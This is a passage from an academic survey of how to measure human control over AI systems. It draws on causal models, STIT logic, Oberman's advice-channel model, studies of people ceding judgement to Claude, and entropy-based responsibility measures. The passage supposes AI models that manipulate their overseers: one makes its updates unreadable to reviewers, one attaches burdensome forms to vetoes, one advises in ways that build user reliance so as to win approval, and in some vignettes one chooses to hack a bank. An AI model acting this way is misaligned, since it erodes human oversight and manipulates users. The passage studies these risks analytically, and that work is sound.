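The reviewer knows how to avoid each kind of mistake but not how to avoid both at once. Likewise, in the logic of Fervari and colleagues, knowing how to achieve each of two goals doesn't imply knowing how to achieve them together. The third row seems the fairest description of a reviewer's job, which is to release sound updates and stop flawed ones.

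Beckers's graded definition gives the probability of causing the outcome a weight of α. On this definition, the ignorant reviewer's degree of responsibility for a flawed update going out is 0.1 + 0.1α, because they thought the update was only 10% likely to be flawed. A reviewer who recognised the flaw and passed the update anyway would have a degree of 1 + α, ten times as high. If the outcome is instead "a wrong decision", a reviewer who passes everything has a degree of 0, because passing everything is wrong 10% of the time, while vetoing everything is wrong 90% of the time.

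The ignorant reviewer therefore does best by approving every update without reading it, so they contribute no more than automatic approval would. They may still count as vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, since vigilance depends on what the human can observe. To give this reviewer control over the quality of released updates, a company has to provide something like the doctor's test, since a stronger veto wouldn't help.

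### When somebody else knows how

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff in Berkeley, less than two months after telling a University of California psychiatrist that he intended to. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) uses the case to define second-order blameworthiness. Coalition C is second-order blameworthy for an outcome if it happened and C knew how another coalition, D, could have prevented it. In the paper's simplified model, Tarasoff's parents could have saved her by taking her away in the right month. The university knew which month that was but the parents didn't, so the university is second-order blameworthy and the parents aren't blameworthy at all. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, which may include warning them.

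Suppose a monitoring program recognises flawed updates but can't block them. If it doesn't warn the reviewer and the reviewer makes the wrong decision, the program is second-order blameworthy and the reviewer isn't. However, the definition doesn't require that the program was able to send a warning. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, study an extreme case in which one agent can act but knows nothing about the state of the game, while the other knows the state but can't act or see what the first agent does. The informed agent could be second-order blameworthy for an outcome it couldn't influence.

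An agent can also come to know how to act by knowing that somebody else knows how. If the reviewer knows that the program can recognise flaws, and can ask it, then asking before deciding works as a strategy, provided the program answers truthfully. Other information may not give an agent this know-how. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) describes a case in which the British, after an intelligence report about the Germans, know that they have a way to save a convoy but don't know what it is.

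### Does ignorance limit control or only skill?

One could object that the person at the lock has all the control they need. They decide which buttons to press, and the lock responds perfectly. They lack skill, as a passenger would in a pilot's seat. Beckers's scheme supports this view, because it separates control over an action from knowledge of its consequences. The separation is also useful in practice. A reviewer without a veto needs authority, while a reviewer who can't recognise flaws needs training or better tools, and a company couldn't tell from a single low score for control which to provide.

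The objection is right about control over actions but much less convincing about control over outcomes. People who choose their own lottery numbers decide exactly what goes on the ticket, and whether they win depends on those numbers, but nobody would say that they control whether they win. They also lack control under Chin and colleagues' definition, which requires a person to achieve their goals reliably.

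It also matters who causes the ignorance. Suppose an AI starts writing its updates in a form that no reviewer can understand. The reviewers can still veto an update, and its release still depends on whether they do. If ignorance limits only skill, they have lost no control, even though the AI has taken away their ability to block only the updates they would object to. We can describe the change accurately by reporting empowerment both with and without the missing knowledge. For the lock, empowerment is 1 bit with the code and 0 bits without it, so a person who doesn't know the code loses 1 bit.

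## Acting through another agent's decisions

A human reviewer who can't tell good updates from bad may ask an AI for advice. Suppose the AI recommends releasing an update (A = 1) or holding it back (A = 0), the reviewer decides (H), and the release follows the decision (R = H). If the reviewer always takes the advice, H = A. Intervening to change either the recommendation or the decision then changes the outcome with certainty, so each has a total causal effect of 1.

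In the release example, the two effects also added up to more than 1, but there the AI and the human each supplied something that the release needed. Here the AI can affect the release only by changing the human's decision. Its effect is the human's effect measured one step earlier, so adding the two counts the same control twice. If a second AI briefs the first, and the first always repeats what it hears, we get three effects of 1.

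When the human doesn't always take the advice, the effects multiply along the chain. Suppose the human follows a fixed 90% of recommendations of either kind. Switching the recommendation from "hold" to "release" then raises the probability that the human decides to release from 0.1 to 0.9. The human's decision has an effect of 1 on the release, so the AI's effect is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. This calculation doesn't determine whether to attribute the 0.8 to the AI, the human or both.

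### Does a free choice break the chain?

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal chain from the first person's act. In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette in the bracken. He has caused the forest fire if a breeze revives the dying flames, but if a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it. On this view, an adviser hasn't caused the result when a free and informed person takes the advice. Hart and Honoré treated persuading someone as a separate relation from causing, though it can also make the persuader liable.

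This view stops responsibility from spreading to everyone who gave the decision-maker a reason. For example, a librarian who recommends a chemistry textbook doesn't cause the explosion that a reader later plans with its help. The view also fits ordinary thinking about causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that experiments have confirmed Hart and Honoré's observation that people favour free human actions over natural events when they select a cause.

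On a purely structural view, the human's decision is a variable with an equation, like any other, so an agent who influences it can be responsible for the outcome. The best argument for this is that free choices can be predictable. An AI company that knows people follow 90% of its system's recommendations can raise the release rate from 10% to 90% by changing the advice, even if every user chooses freely. A measure that gave the AI no control here would miss most of what determines the outcome. The law also sometimes holds one person responsible for what another freely chose to do. *Influence and Responsibility* (Lorini and Sartor, 2015) analyses the responsibility of an agent who causes another agent to commit a violation, and compares it to the liability of an accomplice.

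The structural view gives no natural point at which to stop tracing influence back, since the AI's advice depends on its developer, and the developer's choices depend on investors and teachers. But Hart and Honoré's condition can be hard to meet, because it requires an informed choice. A reviewer who approves a flawed update without being able to recognise the flaw isn't making one, so the chain may remain unbroken. Their view also treats the chain as either broken or unbroken, even though a reviewer can be partly informed. I think the structural view is the better starting point for measuring control, provided we can tell how much of an effect runs through each agent.

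### Separating the routes

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI suggests a treatment, and the patient gets it unless a clinician, who sees both the patient and the suggestion, overrides it with another.

Suppose the AI suggested treatment C and the patient died. The total counterfactual effect of treatment E is the probability that the patient would have survived if the AI had suggested E, given everything that happened. This probability can be high even if E is no better than C, because E might have alarmed the clinician, who would have overridden it with a treatment that worked. A high value therefore doesn't necessarily show that the AI made a bad suggestion.

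A path-specific effect separates these possibilities by changing the suggestion along only one route. To find the effect through the clinician, we let the clinician respond as if the AI had suggested E, but give the patient C unless the clinician overrides. To find the direct effect, we let the clinician respond to C, but give the patient E unless the clinician overrides. The table applies this to three invented patients who died after the AI suggested C. All three would have lived if it had suggested E, so the total effect is 1 for each. D is the clinician's own choice of treatment.

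| What happened | If the AI had suggested E | Effect through the clinician | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician let C stand | The clinician overrides with D, which works; E would have failed | 1 | 0 |
| The clinician let C stand | The clinician lets E stand, and it works | 0 | 1 |
| The clinician overrode C with D, which failed | The clinician lets E stand, and it works; C would have failed | 0 | 0 |

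In the last row, the patient lives only if the AI suggests E and the clinician doesn't override it. Neither change is enough alone, so both partial effects are 0 although the total effect is 1. The effects through separate routes therefore don't always add up to the total.

### Three worlds

Path-specific effects have a problem when treatment takes several rounds, as it usually does. Suppose the clinician overrides the AI whenever the patient is in critical condition. In fact, the AI suggested C, the patient looked stable, the clinician did not intervene, and the patient died in the next round. If the AI had suggested E, the patient would have got visibly worse, and the clinician would have taken over and saved them.

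To isolate the route through the clinician, we block the first treatment's direct effect on the patient. The patient then looks as stable as before, so the clinician never takes over, and the path-specific effect is 0 even though the clinician's response would have saved the patient. If we don't block the direct effect, a better first treatment can save the patient directly, and the measure attributes this to the clinician even when the clinician never overrides anything.

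Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid both errors by using three worlds:

1. The AI suggests E in the first round, and everything then runs its course. We record what the clinician does.
2. The AI suggests C, as it really did. We record what the AI does in later rounds.
3. The AI suggests C and then repeats its actions from world 2, while the clinician repeats their actions from world 1.

The clinician-specific effect compares the third world with what happened:

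clinician-specific effect = P(survival in world 3 | what happened) − P(survival | what happened).

The last term is 0 if the patient died. For the clinician who takes over in a crisis, world 3 combines treatment C with the rescue from world 1. If the rescue would also have worked after C, the effect is 1. For the clinician who never overrides, world 3 is the same as what actually happened, so the effect is 0. The definition works for any number of agents, and we can choose which of them to treat as the route.

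In world 3, the clinician may treat a crisis that the patient isn't having. If the rescue would have harmed a patient who had received C, the effect is 0, even though the clinician's response saved a life in world 1. The measure is therefore better for explaining an outcome afterwards than for predicting what would happen if somebody changed the AI.

The result also depends on how we describe the clinician's options. If the clinician only has a veto, one who accepts every suggestion takes the same action (not overriding) whatever the AI suggests, so the clinician-specific effect is 0. If the clinician must instead sign off by ordering each treatment, the same obedient person orders C in one world and E in the other, and the whole effect runs through them. A hospital can therefore raise the clinician-specific effect from 0 to the whole effect by requiring a signature, even if the clinician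 gives the suggestions no more thought.

### Simulated patients and moving agents

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a sepsis simulator, where both the AI and the clinician were computer programs. The simulated patient has four vital signs and a 20% chance of diabetes. The eight possible treatments are all the combinations of antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. The two agents succeed if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier. To give the clinician a reason to override the AI, the researchers trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities that made antibiotics look more effective than they were and blood pressure drugs look less effective. They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI.

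For each level of trust, they took 100 cases in which the patient died and looked for single alternative actions that would probably have prevented the death, with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8. They found 9,197 such actions by the AI or the clinician, then estimated how much of each action's effect ran through the other agent.

At a trust level of 0.6, where 1 is complete trust, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. So even with a fairly trusting clinician, many suggestions that would have saved the patient would have worked largely by changing what the clinician did. These actions were chosen for their large total effects, so the share could be different for ordinary suggestions. As trust rose, the average clinician-specific effect fell, reaching 0 when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific effect stayed positive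 even then. The effect that the clinician's actions had through the AI rose with trust, because a trusted AI made more of the later decisions.

A second experiment, called Graph, tested how well one can estimate the measure when the true causal model is known. Six agents start at one node and move through three layers of three nodes towards three final nodes. They succeed if two agents finish at each final node. Agent 1 moves at random 5% of the time, agent 2 does so 10% of the time, and so on up to 30% for agent 6. From 500 failed runs, the researchers selected 854 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.75, and for each action they calculated the effect through all 31 possible groups of the other five agents. The estimates remained fairly accurate when the assumed randomness of the agents was wrong by up to five percentage points. Wrong assumptions about how chance enters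 the model could make the estimates much less accurate.

The researchers next aim to find a formula that would divide the total effect of an action among the other agents and the later states of the environment. For our third patient, it would have to divide the effect between the two routes. If we average over the order in which we change the routes, as the Shapley value does, each gets 1/2. The parts then add up to the total effect, but the equal split comes from the averaging rule, as it did when we divided a release between the AI and the human.

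### Influence over a choice that stays open

STIT, the logic of seeing to it that something happens, seems at first to support Hart and Honoré. *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) proves that one agent can't see to it that another will deliberately do something. Suppose an AI could guarantee that a human will deliberately release an update at the next moment. The human would then release it in every history still open at that moment. But in this logic, an action is deliberate only if there is at least one open history in which its result doesn't occur, so the release couldn't be deliberate.

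People often influence each other's free choices, so Lorini and Sartor add the idea of a preferred choice. One agent influences another to make φ true if the first sees to it that the second, when acting on its preferences at the next moment, will deliberately bring about φ. In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear lie on a table, and agent 2 likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. Agent 1 eats the apple, so agent 2 takes the banana. Agent 2 acts deliberately because it could still have taken the pear, but agent 1's choice ensured that agent 2 would take the banana if it acted on its preferences.

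Strong influence also requires that the second agent's action wasn't inevitable. Agent 1 has strong influence here, because if agent 1 had eaten the banana, agent 2 would have taken the apple. Someone who recommends the apple to a person who would have taken it regardless has no strong influence. The logic also covers chains, such as one AI influencing a second AI to influence a human.

Suppose an AI makes a veto burdensome by attaching a two-hour form to every refusal, and a reviewer with doubts about an update would rather approve it than fill in the form. The veto would still affect the release as much as before, and the reviewer can still enforce "no release". The AI can't enforce a release, but it influences the reviewer to approve, and does so strongly if the reviewer would have refused without the form. The AI therefore gains control over whether the reviewer uses the veto.

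The account doesn't yield a number. A choice is either preferred or not, so the logic can't represent advice that makes approval a little more attractive. Lorini and Sartor also take the preferred choices at each moment as given, without deriving them from what the agent wants to happen. To apply the definition to a real reviewer, we would need to know how that person would respond to each thing the AI might say or do.

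### How people judge humans and AI systems in a chain

Carro and Lagnado asked people in the UK and the US to judge short stories in which someone hacks a bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, and to what extent it could have foreseen them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

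In one story, a user tells an AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts, and the AI does so. In another, the user asks only for money, and the AI chooses the method. In the third, the user merely mentions wanting money for a political campaign, and the AI decides to gain power by acquiring funds. Other groups read versions that swapped the roles of the human and the AI or added the AI's developer. The table gives the average ratings for causing the losses.

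| Story | Human user | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack, and the AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | – |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | – |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | – |
| The AI orders the hack, and the human carries it out | 84 | 56 | – |
| The AI asks for money, and the human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | – |
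| As in the first story, but the developer knew of the danger | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| As in the second story, but the developer skipped safety tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

People seem to accept a version of Hart and Honoré's view that comes in degrees and applies to AI systems as well as humans. The user's rating drops from 82 to 51 when the AI chooses the illegal method, and hardly changes further when the AI also chooses the goal. When both parties intend the hack, people rate the human as the greater cause whether the human gives the order or carries it out.

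The ratings add up to 144 in the first story and 218 when the developer joins it, so participants evidently counted the same losses more than once instead of dividing them into shares. The ratings also don't simply follow counterfactual dependence. In the first story, participants rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, even though they thought the losses were about as unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22).

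Adding the developer to the second story lowered the user's rating from 51 to 38, while the change in the AI's rating was too small to be statistically significant. In the new story, the user also left the AI unsupervised to go shopping, which we might expect to raise the user's rating. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI in the second story into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that executed it, and the user's rating fell from 51 to 25. A human's Shapley value also falls when we count the parts of an AI system separately, so people's judgements have the same problem as the formula.

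### Judging a shared drive

In the bank stories each party acts once. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, by Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, studies a longer series of actions in which control can switch between the parties at most once. A human and an AI share a car and must cross a grid of streets to reach the human's workplace in time. The human knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where traffic is heavy, and neither knows about accidents. At some point the AI asks who should drive the rest of the way, and the human decides.

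Fifty participants watched 16 trips, all of which ended late, and rated how responsible the human and the AI each were from 0 to 100. The trips came in pairs that looked identical except for a small difference in traffic. In one trip of each pair, the car would have arrived on time if the human had decided differently, and in the other it would have been late anyway. Participants rated the human about 6.5 points more responsible when the decision made the difference, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8, so the true effect may be zero. They also rated the human more responsible when the decision was bad given what the human knew at the time, but their ratings of the AI didn't depend on the quality of that decision.

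Tsirtsis and colleagues then compared two explanations of the average ratings. For the human, a model that combined the chance of success under the other decision with how expected that decision was had a correlation of 0.83 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for the time the human spent driving. For the AI, time spent driving had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a counterfactual model, although ratings of the AI varied little between trips. People apparently judged the human as the decision-maker and the AI by how much of the driving it did. They didn't all reason alike, however, and time spent driving best explained the ratings of 21 of the 50 participants, more than any other model.

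### From judgements to control

Such judgements help to predict whom a jury or the public will hold responsible, and they may reveal features that a formal measure has left out, but they don't establish how much control anyone had. Carro and Lagnado found that participants still rated developers as highly responsible. They consider this evidence against a responsibility gap, the idea that nobody can be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous AI does. The ratings show that people will find someone to hold responsible, but not that the developer could have prevented the hack. People might blame developers just as readily for a system that no developer could control. Carro and Lagnado also note that they didn't measure perceived control, and that people may wrongly assume humans have the final say over AI systems.

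The role swap is harder to interpret because the causal structure on paper is the same when the human and the AI change places. When the human gives the order, the human gets 82 and the AI gets 62; when the AI gives it, the AI gets 56 and the human gets 84. This may be a bias in favour of human causes, but Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able than a human to refuse an order. If so, participants had a different causal model for each case, with a tighter link between order and action when an AI carries out the order, and a structural measure would also give the two orders different effects. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by telling participants how often the human and the AI each refuse such orders and checking whether the difference disappears when the refusal rates are equal.

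## Advice that is increasingly followed

In the earlier example of an AI that recommends whether to release an update, the reviewer followed a fixed 90% of recommendations. But people who find advice useful may check it less and less, so the share they follow may rise. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice and asks how much control a person can lose to it. The paper responds to the "boxing" tradition in AI safety, which aims to make an AI safe by letting it answer questions but not act. A person's freedom to ignore any single answer doesn't determine how many they will ignore after a year.

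### How reliance grows

In Oberman's example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

The first equation of the model describes what happens in the world:

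xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ).

Here xₜ is the state in round t, such as the car's position, and mₜ is the assistant's message. T₀ gives the probability of each next state if the driver takes the route they had in mind, and D gives it if they follow the message. The driver follows the message with probability εₜ and otherwise takes their own route.

The second equation describes how reliance changes:

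εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ) (1 − εₜ).

The term η(mₜ) measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and it is high for flattering or engaging messages. It multiplies only 1 − εₜ, the part of the driver's behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. The term δ is the rate at which reliance fades when the assistant stops building it. If ε is 0.2, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the next value of ε is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. If every message has the same η, reliance approaches η/(η + δ), which is two thirds here. If reliance never fades, it approaches 1.

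Oberman deliberately leaves the quality of the advice out of the second equation, so that the results hold however bad the advice is. But this means the model doesn't distinguish the driver, who stopped checking because the directions were usually right, from one who trusts a flattering assistant with a poor record.

### Two definitions of power

Oberman measures the adviser's power by how far it could move the world from the person's default course:

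adviser's power = max over σ of TV(f with the adviser, f without it).

Here σ is a rule for choosing messages, and f records how much time the person spends in each state and what they do there, with later rounds weighted less. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two records. This is a counterfactual measure whose baseline is the person acting without advice.

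The person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ).

Here π is the person's plan and V is the total value they get, again with later rounds counting for less. The plan can depend on what has happened so far but not on the messages. This is an enforcement measure, like those of coalition logic and ATL, but it gives an amount of value instead of a yes or no. Both definitions hold ε at its current level.

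Oberman uses two definitions because we want to know how much of a threat the adviser could be and what the person can still secure. The adviser's ability to wreck a plan should therefore count as power. Oberman argues that a single symmetric measure would either attribute the person's own resourcefulness to the adviser or miss a message that has not yet changed the outcome but closes off options.

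Suppose that in each round a person chooses between a hard task they value at 1 (A) and an easy one they value at 0 (B). Alone, they always choose A. If ε = 0.3 and the adviser always recommends B, they do A in 70% of rounds, so the adviser's power is 0.3 and the person can guarantee 0.7 per round. If the adviser always recommends A, the person gets 1 per round, but the adviser's power and the person's guarantee stay the same, because the adviser could start recommending B. Oberman connects this with Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which we are unfree if somebody can interfere with us at will, even if they never do.

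The two numbers needn't add up to 1, as they do in this example, so they aren't shares of control. If the person valued B at 0.5, they could guarantee 0.85 per round while the adviser's power stayed at 0.3.

### Four conditions, and why empowerment fails one

Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

- It doesn't depend on assumptions about how likely different goals are.
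- It measures the ability to change outcomes, not the luck of being somewhere good.
- It gives the adviser zero power if its messages have no effect, and the power of an agent acting directly if the person always complies.
- It lets us subtract what the person attains on the actual course of events from what they could have attained at the start, to get a single number for the loss.

Empowerment meets the first two conditions but, in Oberman's view, fails the last. It counts the outcomes a person can bring about, whether or not they want them. Someone who loses half a bit of empowerment may have lost a trivial option or the one that mattered most to them.

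This is a good reason not to measure the person's loss in bits, but a weaker reason to reject empowerment as a measure of the adviser's power, because Oberman's own measure of that power also ignores the person's wishes. The loss is calculated only from the definition of the person's power.

### More compliance, less control

Oberman's monotonicity lemma states that, for any utility function the person might have, raising ε never reduces the adviser's power and never increases the value the person can guarantee.

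The proof shows that a more influential adviser can imitate a less influential one. Suppose the person follows one adviser 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. The first can give the second's advice half the time and otherwise tell the person to do what they were going to do anyway. This produces the same results as the second adviser, so the first can do at least as much, including at least as much harm.

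This argument requires the "echo" assumption, that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. Suppose an adviser can say only "do B" but gains when the person does A. More compliance then leaves the adviser worse off, because it makes the person more likely to do B. Oberman considers the assumption realistic for language models, since they can produce any text of limited length.

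The lemma also limits how fast control can disappear. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a payoff in the next round is worth γ times as much as one now. If the person can get at most 1 per round, the loss in guaranteed value is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.95, the most they could get over all rounds is 20. The bound is 4 when ε = 0.01 but reaches 20 when ε = 0.05, so it is uninformative for any larger ε. It is loose because it allows for cases where one bad decision does lasting damage. In the example with A and B, each round starts afresh, and the loss at ε = 0.05 is only 1.

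### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

An adviser has a reason to build reliance if reliance earns it something. In Oberman's example, users' approval is the adviser's reward, and those who rely on it more approve more. In each round, it can either give the most helpful answer or send a message that builds reliance. Its reward is

q + αε,

where q is the approval for the message itself and α is how much reliance adds. A message that builds reliance earns c less approval now and raises ε by η(1 − ε) from the next round on.

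Suppose ε starts at 0 and reliance never fades. One such message costs c and adds αη to the reward in every later round, which is worth αηγ/(1 − γ) in total. So building reliance pays if

γ > c/(αη + c).

With α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.909, so an adviser with γ = 0.95 is patient enough. If the relationship never ends, the adviser's best policy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until ε is about 0.47, and then give the most helpful answer in every round after that.

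If ε resets to 0 at the end of each session, the adviser has less time to make up the loss. The table shows the value of sending a reliance-building message in the first round.

| Rounds in the session | Later approval gained | Approval given up now | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.097 | 0.1 | No |
| 16 | 0.102 | 0.1 | Yes |
| No limit | 0.19 | 0.1 | Yes |

The best adviser never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Even then, only the first message that builds reliance produces a net gain, so ε rises to just 0.01 and the person's control barely changes.

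The result also depends on reliance that doesn't fade. Oberman's general formula for the threshold is c/(αη + c(1 − δ)). If reliance fades by 5% per round, the threshold rises to about 0.952, and an adviser with γ = 0.95 would never build reliance, however long the relationship lasts.

### Which safeguards bound the loss?

A company might check at launch that users rarely follow the advice and that no single message can do much harm. Oberman proves that such a check doesn't limit the later loss. By the first equation, no message can change a round's result by more than the current ε, so every message passes the check, even as ε rises. For any initial level of reliance below 1, a sufficiently patient adviser can have a reason to take almost all of the person's guaranteed value. The proof doesn't cover repeated checks of how much people rely on the advice.

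A cap on ε limits the loss in guaranteed value if the adviser can't influence the cap. For instance, an employer could require staff to make 80% of their decisions without seeing any advice. But a cap doesn't undo harm that has already happened. If ε never exceeds 0.05 and the adviser recommends an irreversible mistake in every round, the chance that the person makes it within 60 rounds can reach about 95%. The adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

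A reset after each short session removes that reason, but it doesn't limit how much influence the adviser can gain within a session. If each message has an η of 0.2, ε could reach 0.96 by the fifteenth round. Both safeguards also have drawbacks, because a cap restricts good advice as well as bad, and a reset loses useful context.

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but this may not return the person's reliance on the AI to its starting level. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The control group's chatbot kept no memory between sessions, but people in this group still reported taking up its advice slightly more with each session, by about 0.08 standard deviations. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the increase came from the conversations or from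 answering the same questions every day. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that wiping the AI's memory resets reliance.

### What the model leaves out

The model keeps the person's preferences fixed. An adviser could change what people want while leaving them able to get it, and Oberman's measure of loss would miss the change. Oberman leaves this problem for future work.

The model also leaves out plans in which people use the advice as information. A driver who hears an unexpected direction might infer traffic ahead and choose a third route. Drivers who use messages in this way can guarantee at least as much as they can in the model, so its figures may overstate their loss. Oberman hasn't proved that their guaranteed value falls steadily as ε rises, although it reaches the same level as in the model when they follow every direction.

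People may also lose skills they no longer use. The model assumes that the driver could always navigate alone as well as before, but the driver in the example can't. Neither a cap nor a reset would restore that ability.

### Ceding judgement to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people were ceding their judgement to an AI in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from a week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models do the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for three risks on a scale from none to severe. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of its ratings were within one level, which is a loose standard on a scale with four levels. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

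| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user comes to believe something false | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

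These figures describe what could happen, and signs that it had happened were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may not return to say so.

On Oberman's definition, the driver has lost power even if the directions are perfect, because they could no longer reach their destination if the directions became bad. Sharma and colleagues wouldn't necessarily count the driver as disempowered. They argue that someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, not power, as long as they can still act on their values. Oberman's definition seems better for measuring control, while theirs is better for identifying people who are already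 worse off.

The study partly supports Oberman's assumption that reliance earns approval. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. But approval was below average when they seemed to have acted against their values, so reliance may stop earning approval once people notice the harm. Users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. In Oberman's model, by contrast, only the adviser's messages can raise ε.

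Evidence that reliance grows is weaker. Moderate and severe risks became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users who left decisions to Claude mostly did so at a steady level throughout the conversation. The study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow one person's reliance over months.

Even a longer record of conversations wouldn't reveal ε. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of participants who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they followed its advice, but some of them might have done the same without it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. To estimate ε, researchers would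 have to vary the advice at random and compare what people do.

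## Measuring the human share with information theory

Engineers may want a single figure for a person's share of a system's output, which Oberman's two measures of power don't provide. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose using entropy to measure how much uncertainty about the output remains once everything the machine did is known. They attribute this uncertainty to the human and call it the human's causal responsibility. They also offer it as a measure of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, because they assume such control requires some causal responsibility.

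Their model divides the joint work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing one. Y₁ to Yₘ stand for the machine's measurements, Yₐ for the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, and Yₛ for the action it selects. Z is the action that the whole system finally implements. Then

human share = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

The share is 0 if the machine's variables determine Z completely, and 1 if Z is independent of them.

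In the release example, suppose again that the AI proposes an update on 90% of days and the human vetoes at random on 3%. Updates go out on 87.3% of days, so H(Z) is 0.549 bits. When there is a proposal, the outcome depends on the human's choice and has 0.194 bits of uncertainty. When there isn't, it has none, so the average is 0.9 × 0.194 = 0.175 bits. The human share is therefore 0.175/0.549, or 32%. If we condition on the human's choice instead, the AI's share is 83%. The two shares add up to 115%, so we can't find the AI's share by subtracting the human's from 100%.

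Douer and Meyer considered the degree of responsibility, which they write as 1/(N + 1), but rejected it for system design because it is deterministic and evaluates a known set of actions after the event, whereas a designer needs an average over events that haven't happened yet. They add that most humans and machines are neither full substitutes nor full complements.

Even the human's average degree of responsibility in this example, 0.90, is far above the entropy ratio of 32%. The degree is high whenever the release depends on the human's choice, but the ratio is high only if that choice is also hard to predict from what the machine did, and a human who rarely vetoes is easy to predict.

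### An operator with the final say

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that scans an area and classifies whatever it detects as a target or as "noise", which resembles a target but shouldn't be attacked. A human operator sees the classification, has some information of their own, and decides whether to attack. The operator can overrule the machine in either direction, so the output is the operator's decision X. The human share is H(X|Y)/H(X), where Y is the machine's classification.

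To calculate it, they use signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments tell two kinds of thing apart. The human and the machine each observe some property, such as heat or radar reflection, that tends to be higher for targets than for noise. An observer's sensitivity, d′, is the number of standard deviations between the average values for targets and for noise. With a neutral threshold, an observer with a d′ of 1 classifies 69% of cases correctly, and one with a d′ of 2.3 classifies 87%.

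A rational operator uses two thresholds, a low one when the machine reports a target and a high one when it reports noise. The more sensitive the machine, the further apart these thresholds should be, and the more closely the operator's decisions follow the machine's. If 20% of the detected objects are targets and errors have the same weight for the human and the machine, the human share is as follows.

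| Machine's sensitivity | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third of the human's | Almost 100% |
| Equal to the human's, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal to the human's, both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice the human's | Below 20% |
| More than three times the human's | Close to 0 |

The human share rises when the operator and the machine are both poor at the task, because the machine's report adds little and the operator relies more on their own observation. It also rises when the operator weighs errors very differently from the machine's designers, for example by caring much more about sparing civilians. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the share is under 10% if their response criteria match. It rises to 40–50% if the criteria differ by a factor of more than ten, because the operator has good reason to reject advice based on someone else's priorities.

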